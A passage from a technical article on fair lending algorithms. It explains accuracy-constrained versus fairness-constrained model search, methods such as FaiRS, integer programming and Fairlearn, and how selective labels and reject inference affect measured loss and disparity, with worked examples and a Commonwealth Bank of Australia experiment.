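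| Gap limit (points) | Average measured gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 79.1% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 80.5% |
| 14 | 13.5 | 80.8% |

The gap followed the limit closely, though it did not reach exactly zero.

For accuracy-constrained optimisation, by contrast, Coston and colleagues proved that, with high probability, loss on new data exceeds the limit by no more than a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The disparity is also within a sampling error of the smallest that any model meeting the limit could achieve, but nobody knows that minimum in advance.

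The sampling error is usually a bigger problem for the gap than for the loss. Loss is an average over all applicants, whereas the gap depends on separate averages for two groups, one of which may be small. Of 10,000 applicants, for example, 2,000 might belong to the protected group and 200 of those might default, so balance for the positive class would depend on the average score of those 200 people. If their scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that average has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lender can't reliably tell whether a model meets a one-point limit.

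This favours putting the limit on loss, but not decisively, because the gap is just as hard to measure when the lender minimises it.

### Why small tolerances go a long way

The low price of the first few points of gap is not peculiar to the example with featureless groups. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, such as the weights in a scoring formula, and start from the most accurate model. Loss is at its lowest there, so its slope is zero, and a small change Δ in the parameters raises it only through its curvature. Disparity has no reason to be at its lowest at the same point, so it changes in proportion to Δ:

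extra loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

change in disparity ≈ gᵀΔ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and g is the gradient of the disparity, which measures how fast the disparity changes with each parameter. For a given extra loss, the change that reduces disparity most is Δ = −kH⁻¹g, where the number k sets the size of the step. Substituting this into the two formulas gives an extra loss of ½k²·gᵀH⁻¹g and a reduction in disparity of k·gᵀH⁻¹g. Eliminating k, and writing e for the extra loss, gives

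reduction in disparity ≈ √(2e · gᵀH⁻¹g).

The quantity gᵀH⁻¹g is large when the lender can change the disparity a lot without changing the loss much. This might happen if two features predict default about equally well but only one of them differs between the groups, because the lender can then shift weight from one to the other.

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) derives the same formula in order to give rejected applicants advice that will still work if the lender switches to another good model. It calculates the lowest score that any good model could give a particular applicant. For a linear model, replacing that applicant's features with the difference between the two groups' average features gives the result above.

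In the example with two featureless groups, the parameters are the two scores, gᵀH⁻¹g = 2, and the starting gap is 0.20. An extra loss of 0.0025 reduces the gap by √(2 × 0.0025 × 2) = 0.10, halving it, and an extra loss of 0.01 closes it. A 1% tolerance allows an extra loss of 0.0015, which reduces the gap by 7.7 points. Raising the tolerance to 2% reduces it by only another 3.2 points.

A lender can therefore reduce disparity substantially by accepting a small loss of accuracy. Coston and colleagues searched for models whose loss was within 1% of that of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Among these models, the difference in average score between Black and white defendants ranged from −6 to 12 points. This is not a clean test of the formula, because COMPAS is not the most accurate model in the class they searched, but it does show how widely disparity can vary within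 a 1% tolerance.

The other, less welcome consequence is that the result depends heavily on the exact tolerance when the tolerance is close to zero. In the example, raising the tolerance from zero to 0.1% removes 2.4 points of gap, while raising it from 5% to 5.1% removes less than 0.2. Such small differences in loss are also hard to measure. A model with a gap of 18 points instead of 20 has an extra loss of 0.0001, and on 10,000 test applicants the standard error of that difference is about 0.00008. A lender that insists on no loss of accuracy may reject models that it can't reliably show to be less accurate than the one it has.

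The effect of a zero tolerance also depends on how accurate the benchmark is. If the benchmark is the single most accurate model in the class, no other model qualifies and the gap doesn't change. If the benchmark's loss is 1% above the lowest possible, a lender with zero tolerance can choose a model with a gap of 12.3 points. So a lender with a less accurate benchmark has more room to reduce disparity without losing accuracy relative to that benchmark.

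The square-root formula fails when even the first changes reduce accuracy substantially. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with features that predict the outcome perfectly. Every decision the lender changes is then certain to be an error, so accuracy falls linearly from the start. Credit data are different because many applicants have default probabilities close to the cut-off, and changing those decisions reduces accuracy only slightly.

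### How either limit can cause waste

A limit takes no account of the exchange rate between the gap and defaults. Suppose a lender that uses model C tightens its gap limit from 5 points to 4.9. It must then switch to F, which narrows the gap by 0.2 points and adds 20 defaults per 10,000 loans. At that rate, the four-point reduction from A to B would have added 400 defaults instead of 10. A lender that limits defaults makes the same bad trade when it raises its limit from 2.4% to 2.5%, because F then has the smallest gap of the models that qualify, even though the improvement over C is tiny.

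The opposite mistake is to rule out a model that would narrow the gap substantially for very few extra defaults. With a default limit of 2.29%, the lender has to use B, although allowing one more default per 10,000 loans would let it use C and narrow the gap by three points. The lender could solve this particular problem by mixing the models, using C for 95% of applicants and B for the rest, which would give a gap of 5.15 points.

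On a smooth frontier, the waste is greatest when people set their limit at zero. In the example with featureless groups, removing the last point of the gap reduces accuracy 39 times as much as removing the first. A lender that requires a gap of exactly zero accepts the loss of accuracy from removing that last point, while a lender that starts from the most accurate model and allows no extra loss won't remove even the first point. Neither seems likely to choose this after seeing how much accuracy is lost at each point.

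Accuracy-constrained optimisation also tends to use its whole tolerance, unless the gap reaches zero first. Dai and colleagues found that in large datasets, even the average model in the set of good models, chosen without regard to fairness, uses the full tolerance, because there are far more ways to make many errors than to make few. They advise firms to search with the largest tolerance their business can accept, since the number of available models grows very quickly with it, but to expect to use all of it. A lender that sets a 5% tolerance as a worst case, hoping to lose only 1%, will therefore probably lose close to 5%.

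If the tolerance is more than enough to close the gap, the method can lose accuracy without reducing the gap further. In the example, giving everyone a score of 0.20 or 0.25 produces a gap of zero, but the losses are 0.16 and 0.1625 respectively. With a loss limit of 0.165, the two are equally good solutions, so the lender needs a second step that picks the most accurate model among those with the smallest gap.

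Apart from stating an exchange rate from the start, the lender's best protection against the other kinds of waste is to compute a few models on either side of its limit. It would then see that moving from C to F adds one percentage point of defaults for each point it takes off the gap, while moving from C all the way to D adds an average of only a quarter of a point.

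## How is the model with the smallest disparity found?

Even a simple scoring formula with 20 adjustable weights has infinitely many versions, so a lender can't find the one with the smallest disparity by trying them all. Some methods minimise a substitute for the disparity that is easier to work with, and some minimise the disparity itself. Others train many models and, among those that are accurate enough, keep the one with the smallest disparity.

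### A smooth substitute for the approval gap

It is hard to find this model by adjusting the weights a little at a time and keeping any change that narrows the gap in approval rates. A small change in the weights usually changes nobody's decision, so the gap stays the same and the lender can't tell which way to adjust them next. Zafar and colleagues (2017) add that the ratio of two approval rates is not a convex function of the weights. A search can therefore get stuck at a model that is better than those with similar weights but not the best overall.

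They replaced the ratio with a covariance. In a linear classifier with weights θ, the number θᵀx measures how far a person with features x is from the decision boundary, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. The substitute is the covariance between this distance and group membership z:

covariance(θ) = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ

Here N is the number of people and z̄ is the average of z. With two groups, the covariance equals p₀p₁ times the difference between the groups' average distances, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. It changes smoothly with the weights. The lender then solves

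minimise |covariance(θ)| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*),

where L is the loss on the training data and θ* is the set of weights with the lowest loss. The number γ does the same job as δ, except that the benchmark is always the most accurate model of its type. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the true minimum. Zafar and colleagues suggest setting γ = 0 to get the most fairness possible without losing accuracy. In logistic regression, though, this usually just returns the original model, because no other is as accurate.

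A covariance of zero makes the groups' average distances equal, but equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates. Zafar and colleagues found that approval rates became more equal in their data as the covariance fell, but they had no formula linking the two. A lender that uses covariance as a substitute still has to check the approval rates.

### Who gained and who lost in the experiments

Zafar and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. Adult contains census records for 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, 31% of the men and 11% of the women did. Bank contains records for 41,188 clients of a bank, and the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit. The protected group is people aged 25 to 60, 10% of whom took one out, compared with 34% of younger and older clients. In both datasets "positive" refers to the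 good outcome, unlike in the default examples.

Zafar and colleagues began with fairness-constrained learning. On the Adult dataset, the classifiers moved some men out of the positive class and some women into it. On the Bank dataset, they only moved younger and older clients out, because that reduced accuracy less. This narrowed the gap, but nobody in the protected group gained, and a bank looking for subscribers would have missed some likely subscribers. Zafar and colleagues cite this result as a reason to limit the loss of accuracy instead.

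They then minimised the covariance, raising γ until the two groups had equal positive rates in the training data. With a limit on total loss, the classifiers moved people in both directions on both datasets. Some of the comparison group still lost a positive prediction, so Zafar and colleagues also tried a separate limit for each person:

Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*) for every person i.

If person i's true outcome is positive, γᵢ = 0 means the predicted probability of a positive outcome can't fall. In the experiment, everyone in the comparison group whom the original classifier had labelled positive had to stay positive, and the limits were looser for everyone else. The new classifiers added people from both groups to the positive class. At the same ratio of positive rates, they were less accurate than the classifiers with a single overall limit.

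Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in the comparison group and 40 of 100 in the protected group. With one overall limit, it can equalise the rates by approving 50 of each. If it may not reject any of the original 60, it has to approve at least 60 of each, so it makes at least 20 more loans to people it considered too risky. The real number is likely to be higher, because the classifier doesn't use group membership, so a change that admits more of the protected group also admits more of the comparison group. In the Adult dataset 75% of people belong in the negative class, and in Bank 89% do, so many of the extra approvals are likely to be errors. A lender might still accept this if it has promised that no existing customer will lose out.

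### How FaiRS works

The covariance method works only with certain classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, and only with one measure of disparity. In 2021 Coston and colleagues introduced FaiRS (Fairness in the Rashomon Set), an algorithm that works with any type of model the lender can train on weighted data, and with several measures of disparity.

FaiRS first turns each score into a series of yes-or-no answers. With ten thresholds, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a score of 0.37 passes three and fails seven. The share it passes, 0.3, is the score rounded down to the nearest threshold. Predicting a score is therefore roughly the same task as answering "is it at least z?" for every threshold z, and there are many good algorithms for yes-or-no questions. However, rounding with 40 thresholds can change the gap between two groups' average scores by up to 2.5 percentage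 points, so a lender that cares about small gaps needs more thresholds.

Each answer also affects the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, passing the threshold at 0.3 raises a score from about 0.25 to about 0.35, which increases the loss by 0.03 for a borrower who repaid and reduces it by 0.07 for one who defaulted.

The algorithm next combines disparity and loss into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

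disparity(f) + λ × (loss(f) − ε)

The multiplier λ sets how many units of disparity one unit of loss counts for. Once λ has a value, each borrower who passes a threshold adds a known amount, positive or negative, to a total, and FaiRS looks for the model with the lowest total. For statistical parity, the amount is 1/p₁ for a borrower in the protected group or −1/p₀ for one in the comparison group, plus λ times the number of thresholds times the change in penalty. If the protected group makes up a quarter of borrowers, the amounts for passing the threshold at 0.3 are as follows.

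| Borrower | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group, repaid | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Protected group, defaulted | 2.6 | −3.0 |
| Comparison group, repaid | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| Comparison group, defaulted | −2.7 | −8.3 |

A positive cost favours a score below 0.3, and a negative cost favours a score of 0.3 or more. At λ = 2, the costs favour low scores for everyone in the protected group and high scores for everyone in the comparison group, regardless of whether they repaid. At λ = 10, the costs favour high scores for defaulters and low scores for repayers in both groups. Any training program that accepts weighted examples can use these costs, even if it wasn't designed for fairness.

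FaiRS finds the right λ with a procedure called exponentiated gradient, which trains the best model for the current λ, raises λ if that model's loss is over the limit, lowers it if the loss is under, and repeats. Suppose the lender applied this to the menu of five models with a default limit of 2.2%. When λ is a little above 15 points of gap per percentage point of defaults, model B has the lowest total. Its default rate of 2.1% is under the limit, so λ falls. Once λ drops below 15, model C has the lowest total, and its default rate of 2.3% is over the limit, so λ rises again. The procedure keeps switching between the two models, and the average of its choices approaches an equal mix of B and C. This mix has a default rate of 2.2% and a gap of 6.5 points, while B, the best single model within the limit, has a gap of 8.

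FaiRS stops when no other model and no other λ would improve the result by more than a small margin. By then the mix may contain hundreds of models, one from each round. Coston and colleagues shrink it by solving a linear program that gives these models new probabilities, minimising disparity while keeping loss within the limit (plus a small allowance for the algorithm's error). The solution needs at most two models because the probabilities only have to meet two conditions, which are summing to one and keeping the mix within the loss limit.

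The algorithm described so far minimises the signed difference between the groups, so it would go past zero and open a gap in the other direction. That's useful for an auditor who wants to know the full range of possible disparities, but a lender usually wants the gap to be as close to zero as possible. To find the model with the smallest gap, Coston and colleagues require the gap to lie between −ξ and ξ and then minimise ξ. The algorithm now adjusts three penalty weights, one for the loss and one for each bound on the gap.

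Most of this method comes from *Fair Regression* (Agarwal et al., 2019), which uses the same grid of thresholds, the same costs and the same way of updating the Lagrange multipliers, but minimises loss subject to a limit on disparity. It also compares the groups' whole score distributions, which requires an upper and a lower limit for each group at each threshold. With two groups and 40 thresholds, that makes 160 multipliers. FaiRS needs one or three because it limits only average loss and compares only average scores.

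### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Coston and colleagues' paper gives the guarantee discussed earlier, that FaiRS keeps loss near its limit and disparity near the smallest achievable value. The theorem requires that the models' ability to fit random noise is limited and shrinks fast enough as the dataset grows. Coston and colleagues give LASSO and ridge regression, two forms of linear regression that penalise large weights, as examples. In the theorem's best case, the error in loss roughly halves when the lender has four times as much data, and the error in disparity does the same when each group is four times as large.

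If FaiRS returns nothing, then by the theorem, with high probability, no mix of models in the class meets the loss limit. The theorem also gives a loose limit on the running time. In the same best case, the maximum number of rounds grows with the square of the number of borrowers, so doubling the data could quadruple it, and the lender has to train a model in each round.

The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for the current λ. With 10,000 borrowers and 40 thresholds, this means training on 400,000 examples each round. Coston and colleagues used a shortcut from *Fair Regression*, which calculates the ideal score for each borrower at the current λ and then fits a model to those scores by least squares. This needs only 10,000 examples, but the fitted model may not be the best one. They report that the shortcut generally worked well, though how much performance it lost depended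 on the dataset and the measure of disparity. The theorem therefore applies to a slower algorithm than the one they ran, so a lender using the shortcut should rely on tests with new data rather than on the theorem.

Coston and colleagues tested FaiRS on Australian loan applications, the COMPAS data and a dataset of crime rates in US communities. On the crime data, they compared it with ordinary least squares and found that FaiRS reduced the statistical parity gap without making the predictions worse.

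### Counting mistakes exactly

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object to both methods above. A method that minimises a substitute may find only a small improvement, and the lender may wrongly conclude that no larger one exists. They also argue that a lender couldn't use the random mix of models from FaiRS, because rejected applicants could keep applying until they drew a model that approved them. The lender could prevent this by storing the first model drawn for each applicant and reusing it.

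Their own method uses integer programming, which solves problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each applicant has a variable that equals 1 if the model is wrong about that person and 0 if it is right. Error rates and gaps between groups are then simple sums, so the method can minimise the actual gap. It also has two performance limits instead of one. The new model may not reject a larger share of people who would repay than the existing model does, and it may not approve a larger share of people who would default. These limits are closer to what a lender cares about than average loss is. In the example with four types of applicant, models F and G had the same average loss but led to default rates of 7% and 10%. F approved 30% of the people who would default and G approved about 34%, so a lender using F could not switch to G under these limits.

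The solver divides the possible models into branches, such as those that classify a particular applicant correctly and those that don't. For each branch it calculates a lower bound on the gap, and it discards the branch if that bound is above the smallest gap found so far. A lender can stop the search at any time and still know how much smaller the gap could get. If the best model so far has a gap of four points and the overall lower bound is three, further searching can reduce the gap by at most one point. If the two numbers are equal, no linear model does better on those data. Gillis and colleagues call this negative result a refutation, and neither the covariance method nor random retraining can provide one. A refutation leaves open whether a non-linear model, or one with extra features, would do better.

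Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, one for each combination of three public datasets, two types of existing model and three scenarios, such as a fall in the repayment rate. They measured disparity as the gap between groups in the share of good applicants rejected. With a one-hour time limit, the solver proved it had found the best linear model in 14 audits, often within minutes. In one of the other four, it had cut the gap from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3 when time ran out.

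On people outside the audit data, the new models still had a smaller gap than the existing model in 15 of the 18 cases. The performance limits held up much less well. In all 12 audits on two of the datasets, the new model approved a larger share of would-be defaulters than the existing model, by 0.9 to 41 percentage points. The worst results came from a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, of whom only 200 were in the audit sample. In one audit of that dataset, the new model rejected none of the good applicants in the audit sample but 21% of those in the test sample, a clear sign that it had fitted the audit sample too closely. An exact search can fit the quirks of a small dataset, so a model that is "certified optimal" on the audit data may not be optimal for future applicants.

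### Training many models and choosing one

Some lenders use a simpler method. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers from Upturn (a research and advocacy group) and several other institutions held 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending. They found that search methods varied widely between firms. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models with different design choices and selecting the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. This is accuracy-constrained optimisation by trial and error, and it works with any model and any measure of disparity.

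The difficulty is knowing when to stop searching. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied the simplest kind of search, in which a firm repeats the same randomised training procedure and discards any model that isn't accurate enough. Their algorithm calculates an upper bound on how much the next model is likely to reduce the gap, and the firm stops when a reduction of that size is worth less than the cost of training. If a training run costs $50 and the firm values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it stops once the bound is below 0.005 points. On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than ten.

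This stopping rule gives a lender evidence to show a court, but it covers only the training procedure that the lender chose. Another type of model or another set of features could still do much better. The rule also requires the lender to put a value on a smaller gap, although limiting loss was attractive because it avoided that.

Trying different types of model widens the range of candidates. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five types on US mortgage applications from 2021, with and without race as a feature. The gap between Black and white applicants in false positive rates (how often the model wrongly predicted a denial) ranged from 4 percentage points for k-nearest neighbours to 43 for a random forest. The random forest was also the most accurate, with a median accuracy of just above 67%.

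Samad and colleagues then plotted the value of the loans each model would make against the share of Black applicants it would deny. The random forest that didn't use race had the highest loan value but a high denial rate, while a naive Bayes model that used race had the lowest denial rate. They left the choice between such models to the lender's priorities and set no formal loss limit. A lender with a limit could drop the models that exceed it and pick the remaining model with the smallest disparity.

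The results provide little evidence about defaults, though, because the mortgage data contain no repayment records. Samad and colleagues instead assumed that every approved loan was repaid and that every denied applicant would have defaulted. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with past lending decisions, so a model that repeats a past lender's discrimination is scored as more accurate for doing so.

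### Using software that limits the gap

A lender can also find the model with the smallest disparity by using fairness-constrained software. Each useful gap limit corresponds to a loss limit, so the lender can try different gap limits until the loss is the highest it will accept. For example, when the two groups have default rates of 30% and 10% and there are no other useful features, the lowest possible loss is 0.15, so a 1% tolerance allows a loss of 0.1515. The lender starts with a gap limit halfway between 0 and 20 points and keeps halving the range.

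| Gap limit tried (points) | Lowest loss | What the lender does next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1525 | Loosens the gap limit |
| 15 | 0.1506 | Tightens it |
| 12.5 | 0.1514 | Tightens it |
| 11.25 | 0.1519 | Loosens it |

Eight runs are enough to find the smallest disparity, 12.3 points, to within a tenth of a point. Agarwal and colleagues similarly ran their algorithm over a range of gap limits to trace the accuracy–fairness frontier.

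With real data, the measured loss may not rise steadily as the gap limit tightens, so the lender should compare neighbouring results before discarding half the range. The software may also not support the lender's measure. According to Fairlearn's guide, its reduction methods accept only bounded group loss as a constraint when the model predicts a number, so a lender using them would have to limit gaps in approvals, not in average scores. Fairlearn's algorithms can also return random mixes of models, which create the same problem with repeat applications as FaiRS does.

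### Guarantees, cost and group membership

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Does the lender need to know an applicant's group when deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance (Zafar and colleagues) | Smallest covariance on the training data | One convex problem | No |
| FaiRS (Coston and colleagues) | Close to the smallest gap on new data, under the theorem's assumptions | Many rounds of training | Only if the model uses it as a feature |
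| Integer programming (Gillis and colleagues) | Smallest gap for a linear model on the audit data, if the solver finishes | Minutes to more than an hour | Only if the model uses it as a feature |
| Random retraining (Hays and colleagues) | Upper bound on the expected gain from one more model | One training run per candidate | Only if the model uses it as a feature |
| Comparing model types (Samad and colleagues) | None | One training run per type | Only for the versions that include race |
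| Trying several gap limits (Fairlearn) | None for loss, which the lender measures after each run | Several full searches | Not for the reduction methods |

All six methods need to know people's groups during the search, and Gillis and colleagues note that such data can be hard to obtain. The distinction in the last column matters because using group membership in a lending decision may be illegal. Fairlearn also includes a tool that adjusts an existing model's predictions using each person's group. The lender doesn't have to retrain the model, but it can't use the tool to adjust predictions by race if it isn't allowed to treat applicants differently on that basis.

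A lender with a linear scoring formula can sensibly start by trying several gap limits, since the software is free and the lender can see the trade-off as it goes. It can then run an exact search to find out how much improvement it has missed. With either method, it should keep back a sample of applicants not used in the search. If a model has the smallest measured gap out of thousands, a little of that result is probably due to luck, and only fresh data will show how much.

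## What if repayment is known only for approved applicants?

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether those who were rejected or turned down its offer would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes recorded this way selective labels. Any method that learns from past loans has this problem, but it is especially awkward for accuracy-constrained optimisation because the loss limit applies to all applicants, and the lender can calculate loss only for the ones it funded.

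Statistical parity is easier to check because it compares average scores, and the lender can score everyone who applies. A lender that limits the gap in average scores can therefore test its limit on all applicants, even though it can't measure the loss it is minimising. A lender that limits loss can't test its limit directly. The two balance measures also depend on who defaults, so the lender can check neither the gap nor the loss when it uses them.

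### A model that meets the limit only on funded loans

Suppose a lender has 2,000 past applicants, half with strong credit records and half with weak ones. Its loan officers funded 900 of the strong applicants, of whom 36 (4%) defaulted. They also funded 100 of the weak applicants, of whom 20 (20%) defaulted. Assume for now that unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as funded applicants with the same kind of record. The existing model gives strong applicants a score of 4% and weak applicants a score of 20%. A new model lowers the score for weak applicants to 12%.

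Each group has 1,000 applicants. Three quarters of group 1 have weak records, compared with one quarter of group 0, so the new model cuts the gap in average scores from eight points to four. The model's squared loss depends on which applicants the lender counts.

| Applicants counted | Loss of existing model | Loss of new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded only | 0.0506 | 0.0512 | 1.3% |
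| All | 0.0992 | 0.1024 | 3.2% |

With a tolerance of 2%, the new model meets the accuracy limit on funded loans but not across all applicants. Weak applicants make up half of all applicants but only a tenth of the funded ones, so errors on them get a fifth of the weight they should when accuracy is measured on funded loans.

Minimising the gap makes this worse, because the search favours models whose errors fall where they add least to the measured loss. If loss on funded loans may rise by at most 2%, the model with the smallest gap predicts a default risk of about 10.5% for weak applicants and 5.1% for strong ones. Its loss on all applicants is 4.6% above the existing model's. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 14%, it would now approve the weak applicants too, and the default rate among its loans would rise from 4% to 12%.

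Funded loans can also misrepresent the gap. If the loan officers treated both groups alike once they knew the credit record, the existing model's gap among funded applicants is only 3.4 points, because most of the weak applicants in group 1 are missing. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a gap of zero among accepted applicants doesn't imply a gap of zero overall. An extreme case is equality of opportunity, which compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. This gap is always zero among accepted applicants, because all of them have been approved. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that a prejudiced past policy can leave a new policy unfair even after an adjustment for fairness.

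### Two assumptions about past funding

Coston and colleagues use two assumptions to estimate loss for everyone. Selection on observables means that, among applicants with the same recorded features, funding had nothing to do with whether they would default. Positivity means that applicants with any combination of features had some chance of funding. (The paper prints this condition as a probability above 1, which is impossible. It should be above 0.)

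Together, the assumptions let the lender apply the default rate of funded applicants to unfunded applicants with the same features. In the example, the 20% default rate among the 100 funded weak applicants also applies to the 900 unfunded ones.

Selection on observables fails if loan officers relied on something the data don't contain, such as an impression from an interview. It can also fail because a loan counts as funded only if the applicant accepts the terms, and people with a better offer from another bank may decline. If those people are safer than their records suggest, the remaining borrowers are riskier than those who declined.

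Positivity fails when a lender has a firm cut-off. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender, from 2012. Of these, 180,903 (46%) came from applicants with credit scores below 660, and none led to a loan. Any estimate of these applicants' default rate must rely on data from people with better scores. Even applicants who look similar may not be comparable, because the records of rejected applications show the amount requested, while those of issued loans may show an amount that the credit department reduced.

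De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the data contain every relevant factor. They propose using the consistency of experts' past decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes.

### Three ways to treat the missing outcomes

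Coston and colleagues compare three treatments:

- The known good-bad approach uses funded applicants only and ignores the rest.
- Reject inference by extrapolation fits a model of default to the funded applicants and uses its predictions as the outcomes of unfunded ones. Funded applicants keep their real outcomes.
- Interpolation and extrapolation uses the same model's predictions as the outcomes of all applicants, including funded ones.

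For the weak applicants in the example, reject inference by extrapolation would use 20 ones, 80 zeros and 900 values of 0.20. Reject inference by interpolation and extrapolation would use 0.20 for all 1,000. This removes the effect of chance on who defaulted, but it also replaces real outcomes with estimates.

The choice of treatment changes what a percentage tolerance means. Even a perfect score of 0.20 has an average squared loss of 0.16 when the outcomes are zeros and ones, but none when the outcome is recorded as 0.20.

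| Treatment | Loss of existing model | Loss of new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes for everyone | 0.0992 | 0.1024 | 3.2% |
| Known good-bad | 0.0506 | 0.0512 | 1.3% |
| Reject inference by extrapolation | 0.0253 | 0.0285 | 12.7% |
| Interpolation and extrapolation | 0 | 0.0032 | Undefined |

Both extrapolation methods estimate the extra loss correctly, at 0.0032, but not the percentage. A 2% tolerance would be much stricter with either method than with true outcomes, so a lender that uses squared loss should convert its tolerance into an absolute amount of extra loss before it extrapolates.

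The balance measures need a further step, because nobody knows which unfunded applicants would have defaulted. Coston and colleagues weight each applicant's score by the estimated probability of default, μ(X):

average score of defaulters in group 1 = E[f(X)μ(X) | A = 1] / E[μ(X) | A = 1].

Group 1 has 250 strong applicants, of whom 10 would be expected to default, and 750 weak ones, of whom 150 would. The new model therefore gives the group's defaulters an average score of (10 × 4% + 150 × 12%)/160 = 11.5%. The same calculation gives 9% for group 0, so the gap in balance for the positive class is 2.5 points.

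Theorem 2 of the paper extends the guarantee about loss and disparity for FaiRS, its search algorithm, to selective labels. But the theorem requires both assumptions about funding, and the algorithm must also receive every applicant's true default probability. A lender with those probabilities would already have the most accurate model possible. If the lender instead had an outcome model that wrongly gave weak applicants a 12% chance of default, the new model would appear to make no errors about them.

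Errors in the outcome model can distort the measured gap even when they are the same size in both groups. In the example, the lender left 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 unfunded. If the outcome model overstates the default rate of unfunded applicants by five points in each group, the estimated difference in default rates is too large by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. Valdrighi and colleagues derive this formula and warn that an algorithm may exploit such errors to reduce the measured gap without reducing the true one.

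### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia experiment

Coston and colleagues tested the three treatments on 7,414 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The applicants had no previous financial relationship with the bank. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars, and the median interest rate was 13.9%. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months.

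The disparity was the difference in average risk score between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. The regions are roughly equivalent to US counties. Coston and colleagues counted a region as disadvantaged if it was in the most disadvantaged quarter on a census index that covers income, internet access, English proficiency and other factors. People from these regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those funded.

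Because nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid, the researchers simulated the funding decisions and outcomes. They took a 20% sample of the bank's more than 360,000 applications and trained two random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. One estimated the probability of funding from an applicant's features, and the other, trained on the funded loans, estimated the probability of default. The researchers then used these probabilities to randomly draw a funding decision and an outcome for each applicant. The models under test could learn only from the outcomes of applicants funded in the simulation, but the researchers could evaluate them on all applicants.

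They trained on 4,906 applications and tested on 2,508. For each treatment, the benchmark was the linear model with the lowest loss, and its training loss set the tolerance for FaiRS. They also compared FaiRS with two rival methods, both based on logistic regression. Fairlearn, the fairness-constrained package, used only funded applicants, because it has no correction for selective labels. Target-fair covariate shift gives more weight to funded applicants who resemble unfunded ones and adds a penalty for unfairness.

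The main measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. On all test applicants, the results were:

- With either extrapolation method, FaiRS had a smaller gap than its benchmark and a similar AUC.
- It also had a smaller gap than target-fair covariate shift, again with a similar AUC. Coston and colleagues suspect that the rival method got stuck at a solution that was not the best available.
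- Both extrapolation methods had a higher AUC than every model trained on funded applicants only. Of those models, only Fairlearn's had a smaller gap.
- FaiRS trained on funded applicants only had a larger gap than its own benchmark.

Coston and colleagues attribute the last result to generalisation error, because the same model had narrowed the gap among funded applicants in the training data. But even without generalisation error, a model that narrows the gap among funded applicants might not narrow it among all applicants.

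Testing the same models only on funded applicants made every gap look smaller than it was. It also made AUC look too high for target-fair covariate shift and for the models trained on funded applicants. A lender that tested its models this way could have concluded that it did not need to extrapolate.

The experiment is good evidence that ignoring unfunded applicants can mislead a lender. It is weaker evidence for limiting loss rather than disparity, because Fairlearn lacked the correction that the other methods had.

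### Why synthetic outcomes make the test easier

The synthetic outcomes satisfy selection on observables by construction, because the funding decision and the outcome depend only on recorded features and separate random draws. The experiment therefore shows how well extrapolation works when that assumption is true, but not whether the bank's real unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the rates the random forest gave them.

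Two details of the set-up also favour extrapolation. The researchers used a random forest to generate the outcomes and another with the same settings to estimate them, so the outcome model was unusually well suited to its task. They also sampled repaid loans at a hundredth of the rate for defaulted ones when training the forest that generated defaults. In a set of 1,000 loans with 20 defaults, that would leave only about 10 repaid loans. Unless they corrected for this afterwards, the synthetic default rate was much higher than 2%. At the bank's real rates, the training data would have contained only about 44 funded loans that defaulted.

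Tests of reject inference with real outcomes are rare because they require a lender to fund people it would normally reject. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that researchers usually evaluate methods on accepted applicants or synthetic data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) is one exception, using data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. Filling in missing outcomes had only modest potential to improve the scores. Correcting how models are evaluated was more promising, with an estimated profit gain of about 8% when the lender used the correction to set acceptance rates.

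*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that data from a German bank can't identify the bias that reject inference is supposed to correct. It re-examines 9,780 applications to the bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

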